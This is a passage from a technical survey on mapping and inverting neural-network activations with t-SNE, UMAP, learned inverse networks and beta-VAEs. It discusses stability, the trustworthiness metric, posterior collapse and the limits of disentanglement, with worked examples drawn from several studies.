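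No method was the most stable on every data set. PCA gave fairly consistent clusters on average, but the neighbour lists were unstable for most methods and most data sets. The cluster and neighbour scores could also disagree sharply. Gan and colleagues found that the deep autoencoder had the most consistent neighbour lists of all the methods after they added noise, although its clusters had been the least consistent in the subsampling test. Researchers should therefore test the stability of whichever result they want to report, clusters or neighbours.

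Different methods applied to the same data produced groups that agreed only moderately, with most index values around 0.5. The groups from t-SNE agreed better with those from PCA, UMAP and one form of spectral embedding (which uses eigenvectors of a neighbour graph), with values above 0.7, but those three methods agreed less well with one another.

Consistent results can also be wrong. On a breast-cancer dataset, every method's groups were moderately stable across subsamples but matched the known classes no better than chance.

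The study kept its settings fixed, with 15 neighbours and a minimum distance of 0.1 for UMAP, so it doesn't measure how much they matter. Changing them would add to the variation it found. It also doesn't separate the effect of the seed from the effect of changing the data. None of the data sets consisted of network activations, which usually come in much larger samples. More data should make neighbourhoods more stable, although rare features would still have few examples.

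### When a map recovers real structure

t-SNE and UMAP can still be useful despite these results. Sanjeev Arora, Wei Hu and Pravesh Kothari proved in 2018 that t-SNE separates clusters that are roughly spherical and far enough apart relative to their width, provided the program temporarily strengthens the attractions between points at the start, as most t-SNE programs do. The proof covers separate groups, so it doesn't apply to a continuous curve, and it doesn't rule out false clusters in data that have none.

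Kobak and Linderman's results support the weaker claim that, given an informative starting layout, t-SNE and UMAP can keep much of its large-scale arrangement. Researchers interpreting the positions of clusters should therefore look at the starting layout too. If the principal components don't show the arrangement, the finished map is weak evidence for it.

The remaining safeguard is to use other methods to test any structure the map appears to show, as Wen and colleagues did for the carry strands in Qwen3-4B. A simple control is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the sampled vectors and map the result with the same settings. Shuffling destroys the relations between coordinates, so clusters that still appear can't be evidence of such relations.

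### Trustworthiness

To compute trustworthiness, the score that Wen and colleagues used to compare their maps, the user chooses a number of neighbours m to check. For each vector i, let Uᵢ be the set of intruders, meaning vectors that are among its m nearest on the map but not among its m nearest in the original space. Let rᵢ(j) be the true rank of intruder j, so that the nearest vector has rank 1. The score is

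T = 1 − 2/(Nm(2N − 3m − 1)) × Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Uᵢ} (rᵢ(j) − m).

Suppose a map of N = 10 vectors, scored with m = 2 neighbours, has a single intruder, which is truly the 7th nearest. Its penalty is 7 − 2 = 5. The factor in front of the sum is 2/(10 × 2 × 13) = 1/130, so T = 1 − 5/130 = 0.962. If every vector had its two most distant vectors as map neighbours, each would add penalties of 7 and 6, and T would be 0. A random arrangement scores about 0.5, so 0.6 is poor.

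The same score allows larger errors as the sample grows. For a million vectors with m = 15, T is 0.99 even if every neighbour on the map is actually only about the 10,000th nearest. If Wen and colleagues calculated their scores (0.995 for UMAP and 0.863 for PCA) on all 10,000 activations, the average map neighbour fell about 50 places outside the true neighbourhood with UMAP and about 1,370 with PCA.

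#### What the score cannot detect

Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours but not missing ones. Suppose the data are 1,000 evenly spaced points on a circle, and the map cuts the circle into ten arcs and scatters them. With m = 2 nearest neighbours, only the 20 points at the ends of arcs gain a false neighbour, which is the third or fourth nearest point in the original data. The score is therefore about 0.99998, although the map shows ten separate clusters and the data form a continuous loop. Another score, continuity, penalises the separation of true neighbours, but it would also stay close to 1 here because each cut separates only a few pairs.

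The trustworthiness score doesn't change when a cluster moves across the map, as long as its points keep the same neighbours, so it can't support claims about the distances between clusters. Enlarging a cluster doesn't change the score either. The score also uses the original distances as its reference, so it can't detect a poor choice of metric or noise in the activations.

### Maps of emotions in three language models

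Choi and Weber (2026) used trustworthiness to choose a UMAP setting in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to name the emotion in Reddit comments that people had already labelled. In each layer, they averaged each comment's activation vectors over all its tokens.

They mapped emotions rather than comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier to tell the averaged activations apart, using only comments the model had labelled correctly. They used the classifier's accuracy on unseen comments as the distance between the two emotions. This gave a table of distances between 20 emotions for Gemma and 16 for Mistral, which had enough correct answers for fewer emotions.

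For each layer, they ran UMAP with every neighbour count from 3 to 12 and kept the map with the highest trustworthiness. They also used classical multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places points so that the straight-line distances between them approximate a given table of distances. MDS has no neighbour count to choose, and with Euclidean distances it gives the same result as PCA.

To check the maps against outside evidence, Choi and Weber compared them with people's ratings of emotion words on two scales: valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how intense or excited it is). They rotated and rescaled each map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, then repeated the fit 2,000 times with shuffled labels. The table gives the number of layers in which the real labels fitted significantly better than shuffled ones, at the 5% level:

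| Model | Layers in the model | Matches with classical MDS | Matches with UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 36 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 17 | 10 |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 80 | 34 | 34 |

Chance alone would produce about two matches each for Gemma and Mistral and four for LLaMA. The matches aren't independent, because neighbouring layers have similar activations, but the number of matches is still far above chance. Choi and Weber chose the neighbour count without using the human ratings, so the choice didn't directly favour a match. The map recovers something real here, but UMAP may not have been needed, because it did better than classical MDS in one model, worse in another and equally well in the third.

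Isomap clearly outperformed classical MDS only in one-dimensional maps, where its trustworthiness was higher by 0.155 on average in Gemma and 0.099 in Mistral. In two dimensions, its trustworthiness was lower by 0.001 in Gemma and 0.024 in Mistral, and the differences stayed small with more dimensions. Choi and Weber also chose Isomap's neighbour count to maximise trustworthiness, which slightly favours Isomap in this comparison.

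They suggest that the one-dimensional result comes from the V shape of the emotion maps. Neutral is at the point of the V, and pleasant and unpleasant emotions lie along the two arms, because strong feelings of either kind involve more arousal. Isomap can follow the V from end to end and lay it out as a line, whereas classical MDS has to project it onto a straight axis. They conclude that the curvature is real but modest, and that linear methods are still reasonable for analysing these activations.

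The distances themselves are less reliable. In Gemma, the classifiers' average accuracy was above 90% in every layer, so most emotions were almost equally far apart. The smallest categories had only about 100 correctly labelled comments, which left about 40 test examples per pair, so one more mistake changed the distance by 0.025. Chance errors could therefore determine which emotions counted as nearest neighbours, and a UMAP map that reproduced those errors would get a higher trustworthiness score. Choi and Weber partly addressed this by repeating classical MDS with cosine distances between average activations, which don't depend on a classifier. The maps again matched the human ratings.

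## Getting from a map back to activations

A researcher who finds an interesting region on a t-SNE or UMAP map will want to know what activation belongs there. If the position belongs to a sampled activation, the researcher can look up the original vector, provided the sample was saved. Other positions have no vector to look up, because a finished run outputs only the positions of the N sampled activations and no formula relating positions to activations.

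Even an explicit forward function, such as the one parametric UMAP learns from activations to map positions, can't be inverted exactly. With d = 4,096 and k = 2, it sends many different vectors to the same point. From a typical activation vector, one can take a small step in any of 4,094 independent directions without noticeably changing either map coordinate. An inverse has to pick one vector for each point, preferably one resembling those the network produces. Kernel PCA has almost the opposite problem, since a point reconstructed in its feature space usually has no pre-image at all. One vector per point is enough if the activations lie near a two-dimensional surface that the map flattens without folding. If they vary in more ways than that, every inverse loses some of the variation.

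### Averaging the activations in each cell

The simplest workaround is to average the sampled vectors near a map position. Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues did this in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They ran a million photographs through the image classifier InceptionV1, took the activation vector at one random position in each, and mapped the vectors with UMAP. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the original vectors in each cell, and generated an image that made the layer's activations point in about the same direction as the average. They left cells with too few vectors blank, so the atlas has no images in the gaps between clusters or outside the data.

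The resulting sheet of small images gives an overview of what a layer distinguishes, and it led to at least one testable prediction. The images associated with great white sharks included something like the stitching on a baseball. When Carter and colleagues pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark.

Averaging hides the variation inside a cell. On a 20 × 20 grid, a million vectors average at least 2,500 per occupied cell. Suppose that half the squared length of each vector in a cell comes from a part they all share, and half from parts that are independent of one another. The average of 100 such vectors keeps the shared part but loses almost all of the rest, so it is about 71% as long as a typical vector. There may be no input that produces anything like it. A cell can also cover two distinct groups. On the map of Qwen3-4B's additions,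 a cell lying across two carry strands would give an average that belongs to neither carry.

### The inverse in umap-learn

The Python library umap-learn, the standard implementation of UMAP, can estimate a vector for any map position. It works as follows:

1. Join the N map points into a mesh of triangles and find the triangle that contains the chosen position.
2. Starting from a corner of that triangle, move outwards along the mesh to collect nearby points, and keep the closest d of them (or all N, if N is smaller).
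3. Weight each point by UMAP's map curve, 1/(1 + ar²ᵇ), where r is its distance from the chosen position, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Use these weights to average the points' original activation vectors.
5. Adjust the average in activation space, pulling it towards the vectors from step 2 and pushing it away from random ones. umap-learn's *Source code for umap.umap_* has a separate routine for this step, called optimize_layout_inverse.

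The fourth step can blur the result badly when d is large. With d = 4,096, the program averages 4,096 vectors. If a million points evenly cover 100 square units of the map, the points being averaged all lie within 0.36 units of the chosen position. At the default minimum distance, the farthest gets about 80% of the weight of the nearest. This makes the starting guess close to a plain average over a small disc, much like a cell of the Activation Atlas, and the final step has to restore any detail.

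This inverse also needs the whole 16 GB sample, and the final step can take around ten billion multiplications for each position. The mesh is practical only with a few coordinates, because the number of pieces in it grows steeply with k. The library warns against using its inverse with eight or more coordinates.

*Inverse transforms*, by the umap-learn developers, describes two kinds of failure. Outside the convex hull (the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the map points), the method works poorly and often returns one of the original vectors. In some gaps between clusters, the developers found it hard to say what should appear, because the gaps don't represent a smooth transition. The triangles across a gap join points from different clusters, so the program blends vectors that may have little in common.

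### Training a network to invert the map

Espadoto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning Inverse Multidimensional Projections*, trained a neural network to predict the original vector from its map position. The network takes the two map coordinates, passes them through four hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and outputs the vector's d components. It can learn to invert any map because training requires only pairs of positions and vectors. Training took about 150 passes over the data on average.

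The network that inverts the map had lower error than two older methods on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). One of the older methods, iLAMP, fits a linear rule around each position, and the other interpolates between sampled vectors using bell-shaped functions. When inverting 40,000 positions or more, the network was about ten times faster than the interpolation method and nearly a hundred times faster than iLAMP.

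In *UnProjection*, Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues (2021) named the method NNInv and tested 1,536 versions of the network on t-SNE maps. A trained network took less than 10 milliseconds per position in a laptop's web browser, so a user could move the mouse across a map and watch the reconstructed image change.

At d = 4,096, the 2019 network would need about 21 million multiplications per position and 84 MB for its weights, and the user could discard the sample after training. However, its last layer would need to change. That layer can only output numbers between 0 and 1, so users must first rescale each coordinate to that range. This works for pixels, but a few huge activations, like those at the first position of a text, would squeeze all the ordinary values of the affected coordinates into a tiny part of the range.

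#### Between clusters and outside the data

Training does not determine the network's output in empty parts of the map. NNInv produced a gradual series of garments between a cluster of trousers and a cluster of dresses. That looks reasonable for clothing, but the network would produce a series between any two clusters, whether or not real inputs connect them. The last layer's outputs tend towards 0 or 1 far outside the data, and they could grow indefinitely if the layer did not limit them.

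Espadoto and colleagues also trained a variety of classifiers to distinguish 1s from 7s, and applied them to the images reconstructed from every position on each map. UMAP left a wide gap between the two digits, and the classifiers disagreed about images from that gap. The gap on the t-SNE map was narrower, and the classifiers agreed on a sharp boundary. A clean separation on the map therefore doesn't make the space in between easier to interpret.

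A *gradient map* can warn the user about such places. If B(y) is the vector reconstructed at map position y, and w and h are the width and height of a pixel, it shows

D(y) = √(‖Dₓ‖² + ‖D_y‖²), with

Dₓ = [B(y + (w, 0)) − B(y − (w, 0))]/2w and D_y = [B(y + (0, h)) − B(y − (0, h))]/2h.

Where D is large, a small move on the map changes the reconstruction a lot, often because the map has separated neighbouring vectors or placed unrelated ones close together. D is calculated using the learned inverse, so it also includes the inverse's errors. For example, PCA of a sphere should give a perfectly even gradient map, but NNInv reconstructed the flat PCA surface as slightly curved.

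Another check is to reconstruct a vector from each position, map that vector again, and measure the distance between the new position and the original. This requires a forward map that accepts new vectors. The check can't show that the reconstruction is realistic, because a forward map will assign a position even to an activation that no input could produce.

### How much of the error comes from the map

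A poor reconstruction may mean that the inverse is bad, or that the map position doesn't contain enough information. For squared error, the best possible inverse returns m(y), the average of all activation vectors that land at y. The expected error of any other inverse B then splits into two parts:

E‖x − B(y)‖² = E‖x − m(y)‖² + E‖m(y) − B(y)‖².

A better inverse can't remove the error that arises when the map sends different activations to the same point. Suppose the vectors (1, 5) and (1, 1) land at the same point equally often. An inverse minimizes the mean squared error by returning their average, (1, 3), which has a squared error of 4 for each vector. An inverse that returns (2, 3) has a squared error of 5, of which 4 comes from the map and 1 from the inverse.

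PCA flattens a sphere into a disc, so the points (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) both land in the centre and no inverse can recover both. NNInv's errors after PCA were largest there. t-SNE and UMAP instead cut the surface open, which keeps most points separate but moves some neighbours apart. NNInv's errors after these methods were much smaller overall and concentrated along the cuts, where a smooth network has trouble fitting a sudden jump.

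On MNIST, most of the error probably comes from the map. NNInv's best mean absolute error was 0.062, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. An all-black image would score about 0.13, because MNIST images are mostly black. The five best networks from a large search scored between 0.062 and 0.063, which suggests that a better network wouldn't help much. The reconstructions kept the general shape of each digit or garment but were blurrier than the originals, as would happen if the network averaged over all the images that could map to the same position.

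An error near zero can also be misleading. Espadoto and colleagues describe the error as basically zero on an artificial data set whose vectors formed five round clusters in 50 dimensions. Two coordinates can't record 50 independent kinds of variation within a cluster, so the network must have lost nearly all of that variation. The error was small only because the clusters were tight compared with the distances between them. The same could happen with activations, where the variation within a cluster may be what an interpreter wants to study.

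These reconstruction errors must be measured on vectors left out of training. Almost every sampled vector has its own map position, so a large enough network could memorise the training pairs, and the map would appear to have lost no information.

### Training both directions together

An autoencoder can learn both directions together, with its encoder producing the map position and its decoder inverting it. Dennig, Geyer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Autoencoders for Parametric and Invertible Multidimensional Projections*, tested whether this works better than training two separate networks. They first made an ordinary t-SNE map, then trained the autoencoder to minimise

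(squared error in the vector) + ω × (squared error in the map position),

with ω = 0.5. A higher ω makes the encoder follow the t-SNE map more closely, at some cost to the reconstruction. They also tried a variational autoencoder, whose encoder produces a small random spread of positions for each vector instead of a single point.

They trained each version ten times on different random splits, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The table gives the mean squared error of the inverse on test vectors. They rescaled every coordinate to have a variance of 1, so always returning the mean vector would score about 1:

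| Data | d | Separate networks | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on rings | 3 | 0.228 | 0.033 | 0.118 |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 561 | 0.398 | 0.357 | 0.420 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.847 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.459 | 0.525 | 0.556 |

Joint training clearly helped only on the rings, a set of 180 points, and slightly on the sensor data. Separate networks did better on both image sets. For MNIST, even the best inverse left about 72% of the variance unexplained, or slightly more, because some edge pixels never vary. Two principal components, rescaled in the same way, leave about 90% unexplained, so two non-linear coordinates retain more of the variance than two linear ones but still lose most of it.

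The errors would be higher for a new vector. t-SNE has no out-of-sample transform, so the test vectors must have been included in the t-SNE run. A new activation would instead get its position from the learned encoder, which adds error. On MNIST, the forward error was 0.039 for the separate network and 0.074 for the autoencoder, again on a scale where 1 means no better than predicting the mean.

Dennig and colleagues found that the variational autoencoder gave the smoothest inverse, with the smallest average change from one pixel to the next. Smoothness isn't necessarily an advantage, because an inverse that returned the mean everywhere would be perfectly smooth. The variational autoencoder was also the least accurate of the three on every data set except the rings. Between clusters of clothing images, it produced a shirt with the shadow of a boot. The experiments didn't include UMAP maps.

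#### An inverse that keeps every coordinate

Li, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Manifold Learning for Dimension Reduction*, report far lower reconstruction errors. Their method, inv-ML, uses a network in which every layer except the last has as many outputs as inputs. Each of these layers multiplies its input by a square matrix W and applies a non-linear function σ that has an inverse. One can therefore undo the layer exactly:

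output = σ(W × input), input = W⁻¹ σ⁻¹(output).

A penalty keeps W close to a rotation, so the inverse of W is nearly its transpose. Other penalties preserve distances between neighbours and push more coordinates towards zero at each successive layer. A final linear layer then compresses the result to a few coordinates, such as ten for the MNIST comparison or two for a map.

On MNIST, the reconstruction error was 0.046, compared with 0.53 for a variational autoencoder. But the inverse starts from the layer before the final compression, which has 784 numbers that vary in 125 independent directions. It therefore reconstructs from 125 coordinates, while the autoencoder uses ten. PCA keeps 90% of MNIST's variance with only about 90 components. GIN, an invertible network that preserves volume, also relies on keeping more coordinates: its inverse is exact because it keeps all d of them.

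inv-ML still shows that a network can bend the data into a flatter shape without losing information, but it doesn't provide a way back from a two-dimensional map. Li and colleagues also tested positions between data points by mixing the full-width representations of pairs of images and inverting the result. The reconstructions became noisier as the pairs moved farther apart and as the images became more complex. They attribute this to sparse sampling, since a straight line between distant neighbours is a poor guide to a curved surface. Language-model activations may have the same problem, given their much larger d.

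### Explaining the forward map exactly

Someone who only wants to know why an activation landed where it did may not need an inverse. Arcadia Science's *From black box to glass box* (2025) describes a version of parametric UMAP that can break down each map position into exact contributions from the input coordinates. Its network has no constant terms and uses simple functions such as max(0, x), so it satisfies

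y = J(x) x,

where J(x) is a k × d table of slopes at x. For instance, take a network with two inputs and one output, max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 2 max(0, x₂). At (3, 1) the output is 4 and the slopes are (1, 1), so the inputs contribute 3 and 1. At (1, 3) the output is 6 and the slopes are (0, 2), so the second input contributes everything.

The researchers reduced gene activity data from human bone marrow cells to 50 principal components, applied the method, and calculated how much each gene contributed to each cell's position on the map. Arcadia Science (2026) has since released the method as a Python package. The contributions are exact for the trained network, but another training run can give a different map with different contributions, so the researchers fitted the network several times to estimate the uncertainty. Because the network has no constant terms, doubling an activation vector always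 doubles the distance of its point from the map's origin. The method is therefore a poor match for cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

The equation can't be run backwards. With d = 4,096 and k = 2, J(x) has only two rows, so a step at right angles to both leaves the position unchanged as long as the slopes stay the same. J(x) could still help with editing a known activation. The shortest step that moves its map position by a small amount Δy is

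Δx = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹ Δy.

This starts from a real activation and keeps everything the map doesn't record. The result might still be unlike the activations the network normally produces. The Arcadia paper uses J only to explain positions, not to edit vectors.

### Testing an inverse in a running network

None of these studies reports a reinsertion test. The studies of learned inverses used only images, sensor readings and artificial shapes, not network activations. The Activation Atlas averaged activations from a real network, but used the averages to draw images and estimate which classes they made more likely, not to replace the original activations.

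Fully replacing an activation with its reconstruction from the map would probably work badly. If two coordinates lose over 70% of the variance in small images of digits, they are unlikely to preserve enough information from a 4,096-dimensional activation for the later layers to work normally. A fair test would compare the learned inverse with the mean vector, the average of the nearest sampled vectors, and a two-component PCA reconstruction, on inputs not used to make the map.

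An easier task is to use the inverse only for the change. To move an activation x from its map position y to a new position y′, one could compute

x′ = x + B(y′) − B(y),

which keeps whatever the map left out, much as *Curveball Steering* does with kernel PCA. The result still depends on B being accurate at both positions, so it is least reliable for moves across a gap. It would also have to improve on simpler edits, such as the straight push that Wen and colleagues used on Qwen3-4B, which needs no inverse.

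## Beta-VAE

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns a transform and an approximate inverse together, so unlike t-SNE and UMAP it comes with a way to map points back to activation space. It trains on small batches of activation vectors, which avoids the N × N matrix of kernel PCA. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the VAE in 2013. In 2017 Irina Higgins and colleagues created the beta-VAE by adding a weight, β, to one term of the loss. β largely determines how many coordinates the method uses, and its value can't be derived from the activations.

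### A code with noise in it

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE compresses a vector x to a code that is partly random. For each coordinate j, the *encoder* network outputs a mean mⱼ and a spread sⱼ. The program then draws a random number εⱼ from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computes

zⱼ = mⱼ + sⱼεⱼ.

The *decoder* network turns the code z into a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

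‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² + β × ½ Σⱼ (mⱼ² + sⱼ² − 1 − ln sⱼ²).

In the reconstruction term, σ² is the decoder noise, the squared error per number expected under the model. The sum that β multiplies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the code's distribution and a standard normal one. It is 0 when every mⱼ = 0 and every sⱼ = 1, but the code is then pure noise and carries no information about x. A more precise code has a larger divergence. For example, a coordinate with mⱼ = 2 and sⱼ = 0.1 adds 3.8 to the sum. Using a coordinate therefore lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction term by more than β times the KL divergence it adds.

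The noise also smooths the decoder. The same activation produces a slightly different code each time, so nearby codes have to give similar reconstructions. After training, researchers usually drop the noise and use the means mⱼ as the reduced coordinates.

### Cost and inverse

*Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set-up for language-model activations, which first reduces each vector to 256 numbers with PCA, then trains a VAE with 32 coordinates in batches of 1,024 for up to 200 passes over the data. The VAE's two networks have about 285,000 weights in total. On a million vectors, 200 passes would take about 170 trillion multiplications, ten times as many as computing PCA's covariance matrix at d = 4,096. The work grows in proportion to N, and only one batch has to be in memory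 at a time. The trained model takes up about 5 MB, including the PCA step, and can transform new vectors.

The decoder accepts any code, including one that no input produced. The KL term pulls all the codes towards a single cloud around the origin, which should leave fewer large gaps than a UMAP map has. Results between clusters can still be unrealistic, like the shirt with the shadow of a boot in the experiments of Dennig and colleagues. VAE reconstructions also tend to be blurry, which Fragemann, Ardizzone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications*, attribute to the reconstruction term.

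Normally distributed codes also fit a circular feature awkwardly, because a continuous encoder can't jump from 360° back to 0°. Codes that lie on a sphere would suit such features better. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026), most VAEs built around transformer language models still use the normal distribution because it is easy to compute with and optimise. Those VAEs learn new codes for sentences and don't describe the activations of an existing model.

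### How β decides the number of coordinates

The effect of β is easiest to see when the encoder and decoder are linear. Take one principal direction, along which the centred activations have variance λ, and write t for an activation's position along it. The encoder outputs the mean m = at and a constant spread s, and the decoder returns wz. The average loss is

[λ(1 − wa)² + w²s²]/2σ² + (β/2)(a²λ + s² − 1 − ln s²).

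For a given w, the best encoder has a = w/(w² + βσ²) and s² = βσ²/(w² + βσ²). Substituting these values leaves, apart from a constant and a factor of β/2,

λ/v + ln v, where v = w² + βσ².

This expression is smallest at v = λ, but v can't be less than βσ². So if λ > βσ², the best decoder has w² = λ − βσ². Otherwise it has w = 0, and then a = 0 and s = 1, so the code is pure noise that doesn't depend on the activation. Researchers call this *posterior collapse*. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) derives the same threshold for linear VAEs with many directions.

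Suppose the activations have variances of 4, 1 and 0.25 along three principal directions, and σ² = 0.2:

| β | Threshold βσ² | Coordinates kept | Variance unexplained | PCA with as many coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 4% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 43% | 24% |

The VAE represents the same data with three, two or one "factors", depending on β. It also reconstructs the data less accurately than PCA, because it shrinks each coordinate it keeps, multiplying it by 1 − βσ²/λ. With β = 4, it reconstructs the direction of variance 1 at a fifth of its true size.

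#### The same β in different programs

The threshold βσ² has the units of the activations squared. Dividing all activations by 10 divides every λ by 100, which leaves the same components above the threshold as multiplying β by 100 would.

Many programs also set the decoder's noise variance, σ², implicitly through the way they scale the squared error. *Γ-VAE* (Kim, Perrin-Gilbert et al., 2024), for example, adds β times the KL term to the plain squared error, which amounts to σ² = ½. A program that instead averages the squared error over d = 4,096 dimensions has σ² = 2,048. If each dimension is scaled to a variance of 1, the total variance is 4,096, so at β = 1 a direction survives in the linear case only if it holds more than half of the total variance. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without the exact loss and the scaling of the data.

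Rare features are the most at risk of being lost. In the earlier example, each of the weekday circle's two directions had 0.001% of the total variance, or 0.041 on this scale. With σ² = ½, a linear VAE would keep them only if β were below about 0.08. A non-linear encoder might do better by using a coordinate only for weekday tokens, but it may not find that solution.

#### Ways to avoid collapse

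The 2022 analysis shows that learning σ² during training doesn't rule out collapse. More training doesn't help either once β passes the threshold, because in the model studied in *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023), the collapsed state is then stable and every other resting point is unstable.

Many researchers raise β gradually during training. Lv and colleagues, for example, raise it to 0.5 over the first 20 passes through the data. This gives the decoder time to start using the code before the KL term reaches its full weight. In the linear model, however, the final β determines which directions the code retains.

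Counting the coordinates that haven't collapsed can also mislead. *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) shows that if a linear VAE uses the same fixed spread for every coordinate, rotating the code doesn't change the loss. Two directions of real variation can then occupy two coordinates or be distributed across ten at the same loss.

### Which coordinates it finds

Researchers adopted the beta-VAE largely because they hoped it would produce *disentangled* coordinates, each of which would follow one property of the data. They have not settled on a definition of disentanglement. Fragemann and colleagues give the example of a code that stores an object's rotation as a sine and a cosine. This code meets the common criterion that each coordinate depends on only one property, but it violates another criterion, that each property takes up only one coordinate.

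The KL term pulls the learned coordinates towards a standard normal distribution, whose coordinates are independent. The hope was that a high β would therefore push the learned coordinates towards independence, and perhaps towards the independent causes of the data.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that independence can't identify the true factors. Suppose the true factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and standard normal. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A decoder that first undoes this mixing generates the same activations, so no amount of data can show which pair is the true one.

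The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. In every such case, infinitely many one-to-one functions make each new coordinate depend on every true factor while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Linear ICA avoids this problem for non-Gaussian factors because it allows only linear mixing, whereas a flexible decoder can also undo non-linear mixing.

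A beta-VAE can still find the right coordinates, but only if restrictions built into the method happen to suit the data. In a linear VAE, for example, when the encoder learns a separate spread for each coordinate, the lowest loss lines the coordinates up with principal directions of different variance. Those directions may not be the ones an interpreter wants.

#### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the methods in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, such as the position and orientation of simple shapes. They compared the beta-VAE and five variants with different penalties, using six penalty strengths for each method and 50 random seeds for each setting. All the models had ten coordinates and the same network design.

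Each model was scored on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, a model trained with a bad setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one whose setting was good but whose seed was unlucky.

No quantity that users can compute without knowing the true factors, such as the reconstruction error or the KL term, reliably identified the good runs. Locatello and colleagues then tried choosing the setting that had scored best in an earlier test. It did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the images and measure stayed the same and only the seed changed. That figure fell to 59.3% on different images and to 54.9% when the measure changed too, which is not much better than chance.

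Stronger penalties generally made the noisy codes less correlated, as intended, but tended to make the means more correlated. Researchers normally use the means as coordinates.

The experiments used small images rather than activations, and better regularization strengths may exist outside the six tried for each method. But someone interpreting a network usually has even less information, because nobody knows the true factors of a layer.

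#### Replies

One response is to supply some information about the factors. In 2020, Rui Shu and colleagues proposed learning from weak supervision, such as pairs of examples known to share one factor. According to Fragemann and colleagues, Shu's group also split disentanglement into separate properties, including consistency, which requires a factor to stay fixed when its coordinate does. Interpretability researchers can often produce suitable pairs by changing one word in a prompt, but they have to know in advance which factor to look for. The invertible network GIN uses labels for a similar purpose.

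Sunny Duan and colleagues proposed a way to select models without labels in the same year. Several models are trained for each setting, each from a different seed, and the rule favours those whose coordinates best match the others', ignoring order and sign. It assumes that disentangled models resemble one another, while entangled ones each mix the factors differently. Training the extra models multiplies the compute needed, and agreement between them doesn't prove that they are disentangled. Even with labels, there is no single standard for selecting a model, because *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the large experiment, found that measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

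Kim and colleagues accept that β doesn't solve the dependence on seeds, and instead restrict the shape of the decoder's surface. They trained an ordinary beta-VAE on gene activity in healthy and cancerous tissues. It separated the tissue types, but its decoder turned an even grid of codes into a sharply folded sheet. Their version penalizes uneven stretching and bending separately, and with very strong penalties it gives a flat surface, like PCA. When they removed all the breast-cancer samples and retrained with a different seed, the rest of the map stayed roughly in place. That is encouraging, but the penalties add two more weights to choose, and the method still needs to be tested on network activations.

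### TraNCE and image classifiers

Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TraNCE*, used a VAE to find concepts in image classifiers, including ResNet50 and InceptionV3. They trained a separate VAE for each image class, in batches of 16, on the activation vectors from every position of a late convolutional layer. The encoder shrinks each vector in steps to 32 coordinates and sets negative values to zero, so each coordinate measures how much of a concept is present. Plotting one coordinate over the image gives a heat map of that concept.

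They compared TraNCE with linear methods by a form of reinsertion test. Their *fidelity* score is higher when the predictions stay closer to the original ones. The table shows it for four classes in ResNet50, with averages over the same classes in both networks:

| Method | Kelpie | Chihuahua | Macaw | Eagle | ResNet50 average | InceptionV3 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 95.2% | 94.3% | 95.2% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
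| PCA | 97.4% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 97.7% | 97.3% |
| CRAFT (also based on NMF) | 97.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| TraNCE | 97.9% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |

TraNCE beat PCA by an average of only 0.5 points in ResNet50 and 0.9 in InceptionV3, and PCA did better on eagles in ResNet50. CRAFT, a linear method, matched or slightly beat TraNCE in ResNet50. Akpudo and colleagues conclude that a valid decomposition of image activations should be non-linear, but these margins are too small to support that. Thirty-two linear coordinates already preserved nearly everything the classifier needed for these classes, so a non-linear method had little room to improve on them.

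They also report a *coherence* score, which measures how closely the two sets of predictions rise and fall together. It was above 99% for PCA, CRAFT and TraNCE, so it hardly distinguishes them.

Akpudo and colleagues acknowledge that VAEs are sensitive to their settings, especially the number of coordinates. Raising that number from 8 to 32 improved the scores only slightly. Depending on the class and network, they judged 15 to 24 of the 32 concepts clearly distinct and the rest duplicated, ambiguous or too complex. Partial collapse could explain some of these, though the experiment doesn't test for it.

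### Language models

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) compresses residual-stream vectors to two coordinates with a plain autoencoder, which has no noise and no β. In these coordinates, the vectors from successive layers trace curved paths that straighten in later layers. Since the encoder is non-linear, the curved paths don't show that the activations themselves follow a curve.

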